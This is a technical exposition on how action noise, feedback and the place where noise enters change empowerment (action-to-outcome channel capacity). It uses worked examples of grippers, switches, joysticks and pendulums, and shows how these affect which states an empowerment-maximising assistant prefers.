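We can now give the halving system a more realistic hand. Each executed action differs from the intended one by a random amount ε, drawn afresh at every step from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ:

s′ = s/2 + a + ε.

The person still intends either 0 or 1 each time and still settles the whole sequence in advance. The spring halves old errors just as it halves old pushes, so the total error at the end is

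ε_T + ε_{T−1}/2 + ε_{T−2}/4 + …

and its variance is σ²(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …), which tends to 4σ²/3. The endpoint noise therefore tends to a standard deviation of 1.155σ. However long the sequence is, it never exceeds this value. But the intended endpoints always lie between 0 and 2, so more steps only squeeze more of them into the same two metres.

This is a Gaussian channel with a limited range. If A is half the range divided by the standard deviation of the endpoint noise, then A = 1/(1.155σ). No simple formula gives the exact capacity of such a channel, but we can enclose it between two bounds. A proof in *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (2019) supplies the lower one,

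C ≥ ½ log₂(1 + 2A²/(πe)),

by working out what the person achieves when they spread their choices evenly over the range. The best distribution can only do better. With 20 steps, the halving system's million endpoints are so close together that an even choice among them is practically the same as an even spread.

| Noise on each push (σ) | Endpoint noise | Deterministic model, T = 20 | Deterministic model, T = 40 | Noisy model, T = 20 | Noisy model, T = 40 |
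|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (10 cm) | 11.5 cm | 20 bits | 40 bits | at least 2.1 bits | at least 2.1 bits |
| 0.01 (1 cm) | 1.15 cm | 20 bits | 40 bits | at least 5.4 bits | at least 5.4 bits |
| 0.001 (1 mm) | 1.15 mm | 20 bits | 40 bits | at least 8.7 bits | at least 8.7 bits |

*Capacity Bounds for Discrete-Time, Amplitude-Constrained, Additive White Gaussian Noise Channels* (2015) gives an upper bound for the same channel, log₂(1 + 2A/√(2πe)). This is about 2.4, 5.4 and 8.7 bits for the three noise levels, so the lower bounds in the table are close to the true values. Both bounds depend on the number of steps only through A, which hardly changes after the first few steps. Going from 20 steps to 40 therefore barely changes the noisy score, while the deterministic score doubles.

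With a centimetre of noise, the hand's 1,048,576 action sequences amount to about 42 options. There is one option for every 4.1 standard deviations of endpoint noise, because √(2πe) is 4.13. With 10 centimetres of noise, about four options remain.

Most of the early pushes no longer matter, because they move the endpoint by less than the noise does. A push made seven steps before the last one moves the endpoint by 1/128 of a metre, or about 8 millimetres, while the endpoint noise is 11.5 millimetres. The first of twenty pushes moves it by two thousandths of a millimetre. With a centimetre of noise, three steps give the person 3 bits of empowerment, the same as in the deterministic model, and five steps give just under the deterministic 5. All the steps after the fifth together add less than half a bit.

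The Gaussian formula is nearly right here. Positions spread evenly over two metres have a variance of 1/3, so with σ = 0.01 the signal-to-noise ratio is about 3,333 and the formula gives about 5.85 bits. This is about a quarter of a bit too high, because the formula is for targets chosen along a bell curve, and the ends of that curve lie beyond the arm's reach.

With the same hand, each push on the rail from the previous section moves the gripper by a metre and nothing shrinks the old errors, so twenty pushes with a centimetre of noise each leave a standard deviation of 4.5 centimetres. Neighbouring endpoints are two metres apart, so all 21 remain distinct and the person keeps the full 4.39 bits. In a deterministic model, the halving system is almost 16 bits ahead of the rail. With a centimetre of noise the lead is about 1 bit, and with 10 centimetres the rail is ahead.

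### Slips that leave a record

People also sometimes carry out the wrong action altogether. Suppose a person sets a row of T switches, one after another, to on or off. Each time, they have a probability p of setting the switch opposite to how they intended. The switches stay where they are, so the outcome shows every executed action.

For a single switch, the best the person can do is to intend on and off equally often. The position then has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows the intention is still uncertain whether a slip occurred, and this uncertainty is

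H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The capacity of one switch is therefore 1 − H₂(p). If slips on different switches are independent, the capacities add and the empowerment is T(1 − H₂(p)).

| Probability of a slip | 20 switches | 40 switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 bits | 40 bits |
| 0.01 | 18.4 bits | 36.8 bits |
| 0.1 | 10.6 bits | 21.2 bits |
| 0.3 | 2.4 bits | 4.7 bits |

Slips reduce each action's contribution to empowerment by the same factor, so the total still grows in proportion to the number of actions. Unlike in the unsteady hand example, the total has no ceiling, because each action affects a separate switch and a slip on one doesn't obscure the effects of the others.

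The difference comes from the noise as much as from the devices. Suppose the person using the halving system moves exactly but occasionally slips, pushing when they meant not to or failing to push when they meant to. Every executed sequence still has its own endpoint, so the endpoint reveals all the executed actions, just as the row of switches does. With a slip probability of 0.1, the empowerment is again 10.6 bits for 20 steps and 21.2 bits for 40. Despite a good deal of noise, the model still counts differences of a few thousandths of a millimetre. A modeller who wants to remove these microscopic options has to include some blur in the executed movement, because adding occasional wrong actions is not enough.

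### Bits and reliable choices

A capacity of 10.6 bits is equivalent to about 1,570 options, but the person with the twenty switches cannot pick one of 1,570 settings and expect to get it, because the chance of setting all twenty without a slip is 12 per cent (0.9²⁰).

Capacity is an average over many uses of a channel. Shannon proved that a sender can transmit information over a noisy channel at any rate below the capacity, with as few errors as they like, if they spread each message over a long series of uses, because the redundancy in the series lets the receiver correct errors. By contrast, a person reaching for a cup makes the movement once, and nobody decodes it afterwards.

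To choose reliably on a single try, the person must accept fewer options. For example, they could divide the switches into four groups of five, try to set all the switches in a group to the same position, and treat the majority position as the group's setting. At a slip probability of 0.1, a group's majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The person then has 16 options and gets the intended one about 97 per cent of the time. Sixteen options amount to 4 bits, on a channel with a capacity of 10.6 bits. More sophisticated schemes would do better, but none could offer 1,570 dependable options on one try.

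The gap is smaller for the unsteady hand. With a centimetre of noise, the person could aim at 42 evenly spaced targets in the halving system's two metres and land nearest the right one about 96 per cent of the time. To miss only once in a thousand tries, they would have to use about 27 targets. An assistant that compares situations by empowerment treats a bit from the switches and a bit from the gripper as equal, although one may be much more dependable than the other.

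### Fixed noise in a learned estimate

Researchers who estimate empowerment with neural networks face the same problem. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) train an estimator only on recordings of past behaviour. Like Ji and colleagues, they measure the information between a choice among K skills and the state at a random later time. One network learns which future states each skill tends to lead to, and another adjusts the skills to make those states easier to tell apart.

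Garg and colleagues show that, in a deterministic environment with exact actions, the score saturates at γ log K whenever the skills' paths share no state after the start. With their settings of 50 skills and γ = 0.99, the score would be 5.6 bits whether the paths spread out across a maze or ran side by side, very close together. They therefore add Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation to every action. Each skill then covers a neighbourhood around its path, nearby skills overlap, and the score reflects how far apart their futures are.

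The resulting maps look sensible. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, empowerment is highest at the junctions and low in dead ends. In another maze, it drops sharply at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. Garg and colleagues also adapted an older method that measures information about skills, and its score was at its maximum, log K, almost everywhere. The two methods differ in more than their noise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. The maps also couldn't be checked against true values, because nobody can calculate exact empowerment in environments this complex.

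The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for all nine datasets, on actions that range from −1 to 1. In a separate test on one of the maze datasets, Garg and colleagues varied the standard deviation from 0.0001 to 0.1 and found the final empowerment estimate "highly robust". This is surprising because a tenfold change in noise moves the score by 3.3 bits in the halving system. They tracked one overall estimate during training, so the ranking of individual places in the maze may still have changed. They also did not test zero noise, where the theory predicts saturation.

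The design of the estimator may account for some of the robustness. The network represents the future states of each skill as a Gaussian cloud in an internal space, with a width fixed in advance. Skills whose clouds lie close together therefore overlap in the estimate even when the action noise is tiny. Each action in a skill also depends on the current state, so drift off the skill's path can be corrected. In the halving system, the person chooses all twenty pushes before the first error occurs.

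## Where the noise enters and whether the person can correct it

Noise can come from sources other than the hand, and a person can often correct its effects while still acting. Even with the same amount of noise, empowerment depends on where the noise enters and whether the person can correct it.

### More sensitive controls

Take the choice between a slow and a fast joystick setting. The person intends a push A, and the hand adds an error Z_a. The machine multiplies the result by a gain g, and draughts, loose joints or a blurred camera add a further error Z_s:

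S = g(A + Z_a) + Z_s.

Let P be the variance of the intended pushes, and N_a and N_s the variances of the two errors, both Gaussian and independent. The choices then produce a variance of g²P and the noise a variance of g²N_a + N_s, so the Gaussian formula from the previous section becomes

C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P / (g²N_a + N_s)).

Suppose the intended pushes have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre (P = 1) and the later error has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre (N_s = 0.01). The table compares a hand with no error to one whose error has a standard deviation of 2 millimetres (N_a = 0.04).

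| Gain | Perfect hand | Hand errs by 2 mm | Same noise at gain 1, but all of it after the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 bits | 2.20 bits | 2.20 bits |
| 10 | 6.64 bits | 2.35 bits | 5.48 bits |
| 100 | 9.97 bits | 2.35 bits | 8.80 bits |

A gain of 100 would give the person about 1,000 effective options with a perfect hand, but with the real hand it gives about five, hardly more than a gain of 1. The gain magnifies the push and the error equally, so at a gain of 100 the 2 millimetres of tremor become 20 centimetres at the gripper. However high the gain, the signal-to-noise ratio stays below P/N_a = 25 and the capacity below ½ log₂ 26 = 2.35 bits. An assistant that assumes a perfect hand will therefore place a high value on more sensitive controls, while one that models the real hand will give them almost no extra value.

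At a low gain, the error in the first assistant's model would be hard to notice. With g = 0.1, the perfect hand has 0.50 bits of empowerment and the real one has 0.49, because the later noise is much larger than the effect of the tremor.

The last column shows the scores an engineer would compute after measuring the endpoint noise correctly at gain 1 (a variance of 0.05) but attributing all of it to the world. The score is right at gain 1 and more than 6 bits too high at gain 100. The linear model in Salge and colleagues' survey, S = TA + Z, leaves room for this mistake because T acts as the gain and Z combines acting and sensing noise at the output. The survey allows the noise to vary with the state, so a modeller can avoid the mistake by recalculating Z for each joystick setting instead of reusing one measurement.

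The table keeps P fixed, but people adjust to their controls. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) cites research by McRuer and Jex in which pilots changed how they controlled an aircraft when its properties changed. Someone with a very sensitive stick would presumably push more gently. If the hand's error shrank in proportion, P/N_a would still be 25 and the limit 2.35 bits. If some tremor remained however gentle the push, the limit would fall.

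### What filtering cannot restore

A copilot might try to clean up the person's command before passing it on. The data-processing inequality limits what this can achieve. Suppose X influences Y and Y influences Z, with no other route from X to Z. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

To prove it, we expand the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

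The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y. It is zero because X affects Z only through Y. The chain rule then gives I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Since I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

For the joystick, X is the intended push, Y the executed push and Z the gripper's position. Whatever the copilot does to the command, the person's choice of push can convey at most 2.35 bits to that position. If a filter snapped every command to the nearest of five preset positions, the arm would look steady, but it would go to the wrong place whenever a tremor carried the stick past the halfway point between two presets. A second signal from the person, such as the direction of their gaze, could help, but a camera on the table would not, because it records nothing about what the person intended.

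Capdepuy proves a similar limit for an agent's whole loop of acting and sensing. The loop's capacity is at most that of the motor channel or the sensor channel, whichever is smaller.

The inequality still holds when readings are smoothed over time, because the readings together already contain all the information in their average. If the person holds the same push for 25 readings, with an independent tremor in each, averaging them cuts the error variance from 0.04 to 0.0016. This raises the hand's limit for that one push from 2.35 to 4.6 bits, but the push takes 25 times as long. Averaging would reduce errors less if they persisted from one reading to the next.

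A copilot can do more about noise that enters after the hand. In the example, removing all the later noise at gain 1 would add only 0.15 bits. But if draughts moved the arm by a centimetre instead of a millimetre, the person would have 0.49 bits, and a copilot that steadied the arm could restore the other 1.7 bits. The Lunar Lander copilot helps in this way when it stabilises the craft.

Damping the arm makes old errors fade sooner. It also weakens the effect of the person's earlier pushes, but *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* shows that in linear systems more damping does not reduce empowerment to zero. A slower arm gives the person time to notice an error and correct it.

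### Errors the person can see

Randomness that the person can see before acting need not reduce their control. Capdepuy illustrates this with a logic gate. A similar example is a joystick that moves an arm and has a switch that reverses left and right half the time. If the person cannot see the switch, a push to the left is equally likely to send the arm either way, and they have 0 bits of empowerment. If they can see it before they push, they can choose the arm's direction and have 1 bit, even though the switch is just as random.

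Errors can also build up while the person is acting. Suppose the gripper moves in 100 steps, each of which adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. Under open-loop control the variances add up to 100 square millimetres, so the endpoint spread is 10 millimetres. A person who watches the gripper can use the last step to cancel the previous 99 errors, which leaves only the last step's error and a spread of 1 millimetre.

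A tenfold reduction in spread adds about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of empowerment for each dimension in which the gripper moves. Along a metre of rail, with one option for every 4.1 standard deviations, the person has about 24 options with their eyes shut and 240 with them open. A noise model that assumes open-loop control can therefore understate what people can do, whereas a deterministic model overstates it.

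The person has to take in enough information to make the correction. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove that a controller that gathers *n* bits about the state can remove at most *n* more bits of uncertainty from the outcome than the best open-loop controller. Their simplest example is a controller that can only flip a binary digit or leave it alone. It cannot make the digit more predictable if it acts blindly, but if it reads the digit first, it can make it zero every time, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty.

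By the same rule, the person at the gripper needs at least 3.3 bits of information about its position to gain 3.3 bits of precision. If they misjudge the position by 3 millimetres and correct accordingly, the final spread is about 3.2 millimetres (√(3² + 1²)), which loses half of the 3.3-bit gain. Human noise also grows with force, so a large last-moment correction adds error. With 20-millisecond steps and a 200-millisecond reaction time, the person can't correct the errors of the last ten steps, and the spread is again about 3.2 millimetres.

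### How much feedback matters

Salge and colleagues conjecture in a footnote to their survey that closed-loop empowerment will differ little from open-loop empowerment in most scenarios. They also report that Capdepuy showed by example that feedback increases empowerment. These claims are compatible because the effect of feedback depends heavily on the system.

Without noise there are no errors to correct, and the two values are equal in the deterministic example of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. The early maze experiments were also deterministic, so the conjecture fits them. It fits the halving system too, where the spring removes most of each old error by itself. Even perfect correction would reduce the endpoint spread there only from 1.155σ to σ, a gain of 0.2 bits.

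If an uncorrected error doubles at every step, roughly as it does when a balanced pole starts to tip, the open-loop spread after ten steps is 591σ. A person who can see the pole and push hard enough can keep the spread to σ, a difference of 9.2 bits.

Capdepuy's thesis gives the general rule from information theory that feedback cannot raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, one in which earlier uses have no effect on later ones, but can raise the capacity of a channel with memory. The row of switches from the previous section is memoryless. The person cannot go back to a switch, and seeing that they set the third one wrongly doesn't help them set the fourth, so feedback doesn't change their empowerment. The gripper has memory because its position contains the sum of all the errors so far.

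### Directed information

When people react to what they see, ordinary mutual information can overstate their influence. For example, suppose a joystick is unplugged and the gripper moves left or right at random. If the person watches the gripper and moves the stick the same way a moment later, the pushes and the movements share 1 bit of mutual information, even though the pushes have no effect.

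Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only the influence of actions on states:

I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁).

Each term measures how much information the actions up to time t give about the state at time t, beyond what the earlier states give. With the unplugged joystick, every term is zero because a push that copies the last lurch gives no information about the next one. *Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems* (2013) describes directed information as instrumental in finding the capacity of channels with feedback.

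The missing bit runs from the gripper to the hand. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) builds on a conservation law by which the mutual information between actions and observations is the sum of the directed information in the two directions. The paper uses the flow from observations to actions to define an agent's plasticity, which is how much its observations can shape its actions. A person who corrects errors needs some plasticity and some empowerment. The paper proves that the two can be in tension, so an agent may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

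Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that any policy can produce. A policy can choose the whole action sequence in advance, in which case directed information equals mutual information, so closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment.

The choice of outcome still matters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the whole trajectory as the outcome. If we do the same in the 100-step example, anyone with a full record can subtract each position from the next and recover every push, blurred only by that step's error. The channel from pushes to trajectory is therefore memoryless, so feedback adds nothing to its capacity. Feedback adds the extra 3.3 bits only if the outcome is the gripper's final position.

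Capdepuy's thesis gives formulas for both kinds of outcome. One can also replace the list of actions with a choice among policies, such as "go to the cup and correct on the way", and measure how much information the endpoint gives about that choice. The skills in Ji and colleagues' work are policies of this kind.

### Preferring the corner

Open-loop scores can also rank places in the wrong order. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) shows this with a small grid world. A narrow corridor in one corner leads to an open square with cells coloured like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe moves, and on the other only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to the corner, where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, leaving the agent where it was.

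An agent that observes where it is can always pick a safe move and can travel all over the square. An agent that fixes its moves in advance loses track of the colour it is standing on as soon as one move fails, and soon makes an unsafe one. Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six moves. It was low throughout the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent that maximised it would stay in the corridor. With closed-loop policies, they argue, empowerment grows quadratically with sequence length and the centre is the best place to be. An assistant that used the open-loop score would therefore steer a competent person into the corridor.

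In another experiment, agents trained in ordinary grid worlds where the environment pushed them in a random direction after each step. One version saw every state along the way, and the other saw only the first and last. The table gives the estimated number of different states each version could reliably reach.

| Grid | Steps | Open loop | Closed loop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 by 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 1.1 bits |
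| Open, 10 by 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 1.8 bits |
| Open, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 | 1.9 bits |
| Four rooms, 15 by 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 2.5 bits |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 | 3.3 bits |

On the 10 by 10 grid, doubling the number of steps adds less than half a state for the open-loop agent, because the extra moves also add noise. These figures are less precise than the exact ones for the chessboard world. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) found that the training method used to produce them is biased in environments with randomness and can settle on solutions below the true maximum. Still, training error alone can't easily explain a gap of almost ten to one in the largest grid.

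### A coarse push and a fine one

Feedback also changes how useful a sensitive joystick is. Seeing the gripper does not make the person's next push steadier, so at a gain of 100 every correction misses by another 20 centimetres. But a copilot that can change the gain between pushes can use a high gain for reach and a low one for precision.

With the same hand as before and a gain of 10, the first push has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres across the table and lands about 2 centimetres from where the person wanted. The copilot then lowers the gain to 2. The person sees the miss and cancels it with a second push no larger than the first, which leaves an error of about 4 millimetres. Together, the two pushes give 4.6 bits, close to the limit of 4.7 bits for two uses of this hand.

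Two blind pushes at a gain of 10 would give 2.8 bits. If the person could look but the gain stayed at 10, the second push would also miss by 2 centimetres, and the two pushes would give at most about 3.3 bits. The copilot doesn't need to know the target, because it lowers the gain after the first push wherever the gripper has stopped.

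## When the noise level changes what an assistant prefers

Suppose the copilot can hold the gripper either in a narrow slot or in front of a long shelf. In the slot, the person's action sequences lead to 1,000 different endpoints spread evenly over 1 centimetre. At the shelf, they lead to 8 endpoints spaced 1 metre apart. Without noise, empowerment is log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits in the slot and log₂ 8 = 3 bits at the shelf, so a copilot that maximises empowerment moves the gripper to the slot.

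The table gives both places the same endpoint noise.

| Endpoint noise (standard deviation) | Slot: 1,000 endpoints in 1 cm | Shelf: 8 endpoints 1 m apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.97 bits | 3 bits |
| 0.01 mm | 7.9 bits | 3 bits |
| 0.1 mm | 4.6 bits | 3 bits |
| 0.3 mm | 3.0 to 3.2 bits | 3 bits |
| 1 mm | 1.4 to 1.8 bits | 3 bits |
| 1 cm | under 0.17 bits | 3 bits |

The figures for the slot come from the two bounds used earlier for the halving system, which is why two of them are ranges. A simpler argument works for the last row. Positions within a single centimetre have a variance of at most 0.25 cm², so with a noise variance of 1 cm² the Gaussian formula gives an upper bound of ½ log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.16 bits.

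The ranking flips when the noise is between 0.30 and 0.35 millimetres. The same amount of noise removes almost all of the computed empowerment in the slot and none in the other place, so its effect cannot be modelled by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Each ranking is right for some users. A watchmaker who can place a part to within a tenth of a millimetre has more options in the slot. Someone reaching for a cup with a joystick does not, but a copilot that assumes precise control would still take them there.

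*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an agent keeps flipping a switch with many settings because the switch is easy to manipulate and responds predictably. According to the paper, changing the agent is unlikely to solve this, and it proposes limits in the environment instead, such as energy that runs down. A realistic noise level would help if the settings were so close together that a hand would sometimes land on the wrong one, but not if the switch were a dial with a thousand settings that click firmly into place.

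### Dividing the effort between directions

The slot and the shelf differ in scale. Changing the noise level can also reverse the ranking of two situations of similar scale if the person's pushes act in several directions at once, as they do when a gripper moves across a table.

The linear model S = TA + Z from the previous section covers this case if A is the list of pushes, S the list of numbers that describes the endpoint and T a matrix of weights. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, finds new axes for the pushes and the endpoints such that each push axis moves the endpoint along one axis only. The problem then splits into separate Gaussian channels, known as parallel channels, each with its own gain gᵢ. If the noise has the same variance N in every direction, their capacities add up:

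C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ²Pᵢ/N), where the Pᵢ add up to at most P.

Pᵢ is the part of the total push variance P that goes into channel i. The gain appears squared because multiplying a quantity by g multiplies its variance by g². *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2012) introduced this method for empowerment, but prints the gain without the square. It also shows how to handle noise that differs between directions, by rescaling the endpoint axes until the noise is equal, which leaves the mutual information unchanged.

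The remaining problem is how to divide P. An extra unit of variance in channel i adds capacity at the rate

1 / [2 ln 2 · (N/gᵢ² + Pᵢ)].

The channel with the largest gain adds the most capacity per unit of power at first, but this return falls as its power Pᵢ grows. The best strategy puts all the power into that channel until its return drops to that of the second-best channel, then divides any further power between both. Once all the power is allocated, N/gᵢ² + Pᵢ is the same for every channel in use.

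This procedure is called water-filling because it resembles pouring water into a tank with a stepped floor. The floor under channel i is N/gᵢ² high, the amount of water is P, and the water settles at one level, leaving any higher steps dry. If the squared gains are 9 and 1 and N = 1, the floors are at 1/9 and 1, so the first 8/9 of a unit of variance goes only to the first channel. With P = 10, the level rises to 5.56, the two channels receive 5.44 and 4.56, and the capacity is 4.06 bits.

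### One strong direction or two weaker ones

Now suppose the copilot can choose between two joystick settings. Setting A locks the stick to one axis and triples its effect there, so the squared gains are 9 and 0. Setting B doubles the effect in both directions, so they are 4 and 4. Write ρ for P/N, the signal-to-noise ratio at a gain of 1. Under A all the variance goes into the only working channel, and under B water-filling splits it evenly:

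E(A) = ½ log₂(1 + 9ρ)

E(B) = 2 · ½ log₂(1 + 4ρ/2) = log₂(1 + 2ρ).

The two are equal when (1 + 2ρ)² = 1 + 9ρ. This simplifies to 4ρ² = 5ρ, so they cross at ρ = 1.25.

| ρ = P/N | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.23 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 1.25 | 1.81 bits | 1.81 bits |
| 10 | 3.25 bits | 4.39 bits |
| 100 | 4.91 bits | 7.65 bits |

When noise is heavy, the person does best by concentrating on one direction where pushes go far. A second direction is worth more than extra reach in the first when noise is light, because each halving of the noise then adds one bit in each direction. An engineer who assumes too little noise would therefore choose B for a person who is better off with A.

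In this calculation the noise enters after the hand. Tremor works differently, because the gain multiplies it too. Let N_a be the variance of the tremor on each axis, and fix both the push variance P and the later noise N_s at 1. Then

E(A) = ½ log₂(1 + 9/(9N_a + 1))

E(B) = log₂(1 + 2/(4N_a + 1)).

With an exact hand, A leads by 1.66 bits to 1.58. The two tie at N_a = 1/16, a tremor with a standard deviation of 0.25. With a tremor of 0.5, B leads by 1.00 bits to 0.96. In this example, more tremor moves the preference from A to B, whereas more noise after the hand moves it from B to A. Tremor lowers A's score more because A has the higher gain. The differences are small here, but an assistant that picks the higher score would still switch settings. An engineer who puts the noise in the wrong part of the model could therefore adjust the ranking in the wrong direction.

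### The pendulum that stays down

A motorised pendulum driven by empowerment usually swings upright, as Jung and colleagues' pendulum does. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) reports that its learned controller reliably swings the pendulum up. The common intuition for this behaviour applies to weak motors. According to *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, a pendulum driven with little energy can controllably reach fewer states from the bottom than from the top.

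In their 2012 study, Salge and colleagues found that the pendulum does not always swing up. They described its state by angle and angular velocity, set the noise variance to 1, and calculated empowerment for four successive pushes, each lasting Δt, with a total variance limit of P. The method needs at least three pushes because, with fewer, gravity has no time to act on the movement caused by the first, and empowerment is nearly the same in every state. A controller running at 100 steps a second then compared where several possible pushes would lead after half a second and chose the one that led to the state with the highest empowerment.

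The pendulum started at rest at the bottom. Salge and colleagues varied P and Δt separately from 0.1 to 1.5. In some runs the pendulum swung up and came to rest at the top, in some it kept oscillating, and in some it stayed at the bottom. For every value of P, it reached the top with at least one Δt, so the motor was never too weak. At a given P, the differences in behaviour came from the empowerment landscapes.

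To see why, they mapped the landscapes for values of P from 0.1 to 5. With Δt at 0.7, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position as P increased, and at the higher values the pendulum stayed there. They call this an inversion of the landscape, in which one state scores higher than another at low power but lower at high power. Their explanation, which also applies to the joystick settings, is that only the largest gain matters at low power, while both gains matter at high power.

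We can check the mechanism with a simplified pendulum in which gravity divided by length is 1, each of the four pushes lasts 0.7 seconds, and the final angle and final angular velocity have the same noise variance N. Near the top, gravity carries the pendulum further in the direction it is already moving. One unit of push at the start therefore changes the final angle by 1.71 radians and the final velocity by 1.73 radians per second. The second push changes both in nearly the same proportion, so the pushes largely duplicate one another. The squared gains are 8.94 and 0.24.

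Near the bottom, gravity pulls the pendulum back. A first push changes the final angle by 1.23 radians but the final velocity by −0.33, because by then the pendulum is on its way back, while the last push changes only the velocity. With such different effects, the person can set the angle and the velocity more independently, and the squared gains are 2.77 and 1.16. Water-filling gives these scores:

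| P/N | Upright | Hanging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 12.7 | 3.65 bits | 3.65 bits |
| 100 | 6.27 bits | 6.50 bits |

Since the capacity depends only on P/N, raising P from 0.1 to 5 with the noise fixed changes the landscape in the same way as keeping P at 0.1 and dividing the assumed noise variance N by 50 (the standard deviation by about 7). This equivalence applies only to the scores, because P also set how hard the motor could push in the experiment. Runs with a higher P therefore had a stronger motor as well as a different landscape. Nobody has yet repeated the test varying only the assumed noise.

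That difference matters for judging the inversion. Salge and colleagues noticed that the inversion happens at roughly the point where the motor becomes strong enough to reach any position without first swinging back and forth, and they suspected that it reflects a real change in the system. In their survey, they state more bluntly that an agent with a strong engine can wait at the bottom because it can get anywhere from there. A weak motor combined with a very low noise assumption produces the same landscape, but that pendulum can't reach every position from the bottom. It only has many finely separated states nearby, much like the gripper in the slot.

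The length of each push, Δt, also affected the outcome. With a very short Δt, the controller sometimes pushed the pendulum up to the point where gravity balanced the motor and left it stuck there, and with a very long one, the linear approximation became inaccurate. Chung and colleagues report a similar sensitivity in their newer controller, whose performance did not improve steadily as they lengthened the planning horizon. Because the horizon affects the gains, it also affects the noise level at which two states swap ranks.

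### Noise that passes through the same dynamics

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of noise in their pendulum model. Process noise jolts the pendulum while it moves, and observation noise blurs the reading of its final state. In their linear approximation, process noise passes through the same sequence of gains as the motor's pushes, so it rescales the empowerment landscape and changes the pendulum's behaviour. Observation noise determines how finely the model distinguishes final states, and the researchers consider this noise essential for comparing empowerment between states.

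The simplified pendulum shows why. Suppose the only noise is a random error on each push, with the same variance N every time, and the final reading is exact. Gravity then magnifies or shrinks the errors by the same factor as the intended pushes, so the factor cancels. The upright and hanging positions both score log₂(1 + ρ/2) for every ρ, and the scores give the controller no reason to move. A model whose only noise is tremor can therefore be as uninformative as a deterministic one, although its scores are finite. With only tremor, joystick setting B would score higher than A at every noise level, because B has two working directions and A has one.

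Other agents can also be a source of noise. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) joined the tips of two motorised pendulums with an elastic tendon. They calculated each agent's empowerment by treating the other's possible pushes as additional noise. Each agent maximised its own empowerment, and the researchers varied the maximum torque of each motor. A much stronger pendulum typically stood upright and held the weaker one down, while two of similar strength could both stand up.

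In another version, the right-hand agent acted as an assistant, maximising the left-hand agent's empowerment. The left pendulum then reached the top over a much larger range of torques, including some at which it could not under the selfish arrangement. As in the 2012 study, the experiment varied strength and kept the sensor noise fixed, so it shows that an assistant's behaviour depends on relative power but doesn't isolate the effect of an assumed noise level. The noise from the other agent also depends on the positions of both pendulums, so the total noise varies from state to state.

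### When equal noise drops out of the ranking

Daubt and Redder argue that noise need not affect the ranking at all. They consider a deterministic system in which an action a taken in state s leads to g(s, a), and add Gaussian noise W with a standard deviation of ε. Subtracting the entropy of the noise, as in the Gaussian formula, gives

E(s) = max h(g(s, A)) − log₂(ε√(2πe)),

where h is differential entropy and the maximum is over the probabilities of the actions. The last term is the same in every state, so the state that maximises E is the one that maximises the first term, the logarithm of the reachable volume, which doesn't contain ε.

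The subtraction is correct, but the first term should be the entropy of the noisy outcome, h(g(s, A) + W), because noise widens the spread of outcomes as well as making each one less certain. For a gripper that can stop anywhere in a 1-centimetre slot with 1 centimetre of noise, using the exact outcome gives 0 − 2.05 = −2.05 bits, which is impossible because mutual information is never negative. The true value is about 0.16 bits. Using the exact outcome is a good approximation only when the noise is small compared with the range of outcomes.

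The water-filling formula shows how small it has to be. When all k channels are in use, the empowerment is exactly

E = (k/2) log₂[(ρ + Σ 1/gᵢ²)/k] + ½ log₂(g₁² · g₂² · … · gₖ²).

The last term measures how much the system stretches the volume of possible pushes when it maps them to endpoints. If ρ is much larger than Σ 1/gᵢ², we can ignore that sum, and the first term becomes (k/2) log₂(ρ/k). This is the same for any two states with the same k and the same noise, so their empowerment differs only through the last term. Daubt and Redder's argument therefore needs a high signal-to-noise ratio in every controllable direction, equal noise in every state, and the same number of controllable directions.

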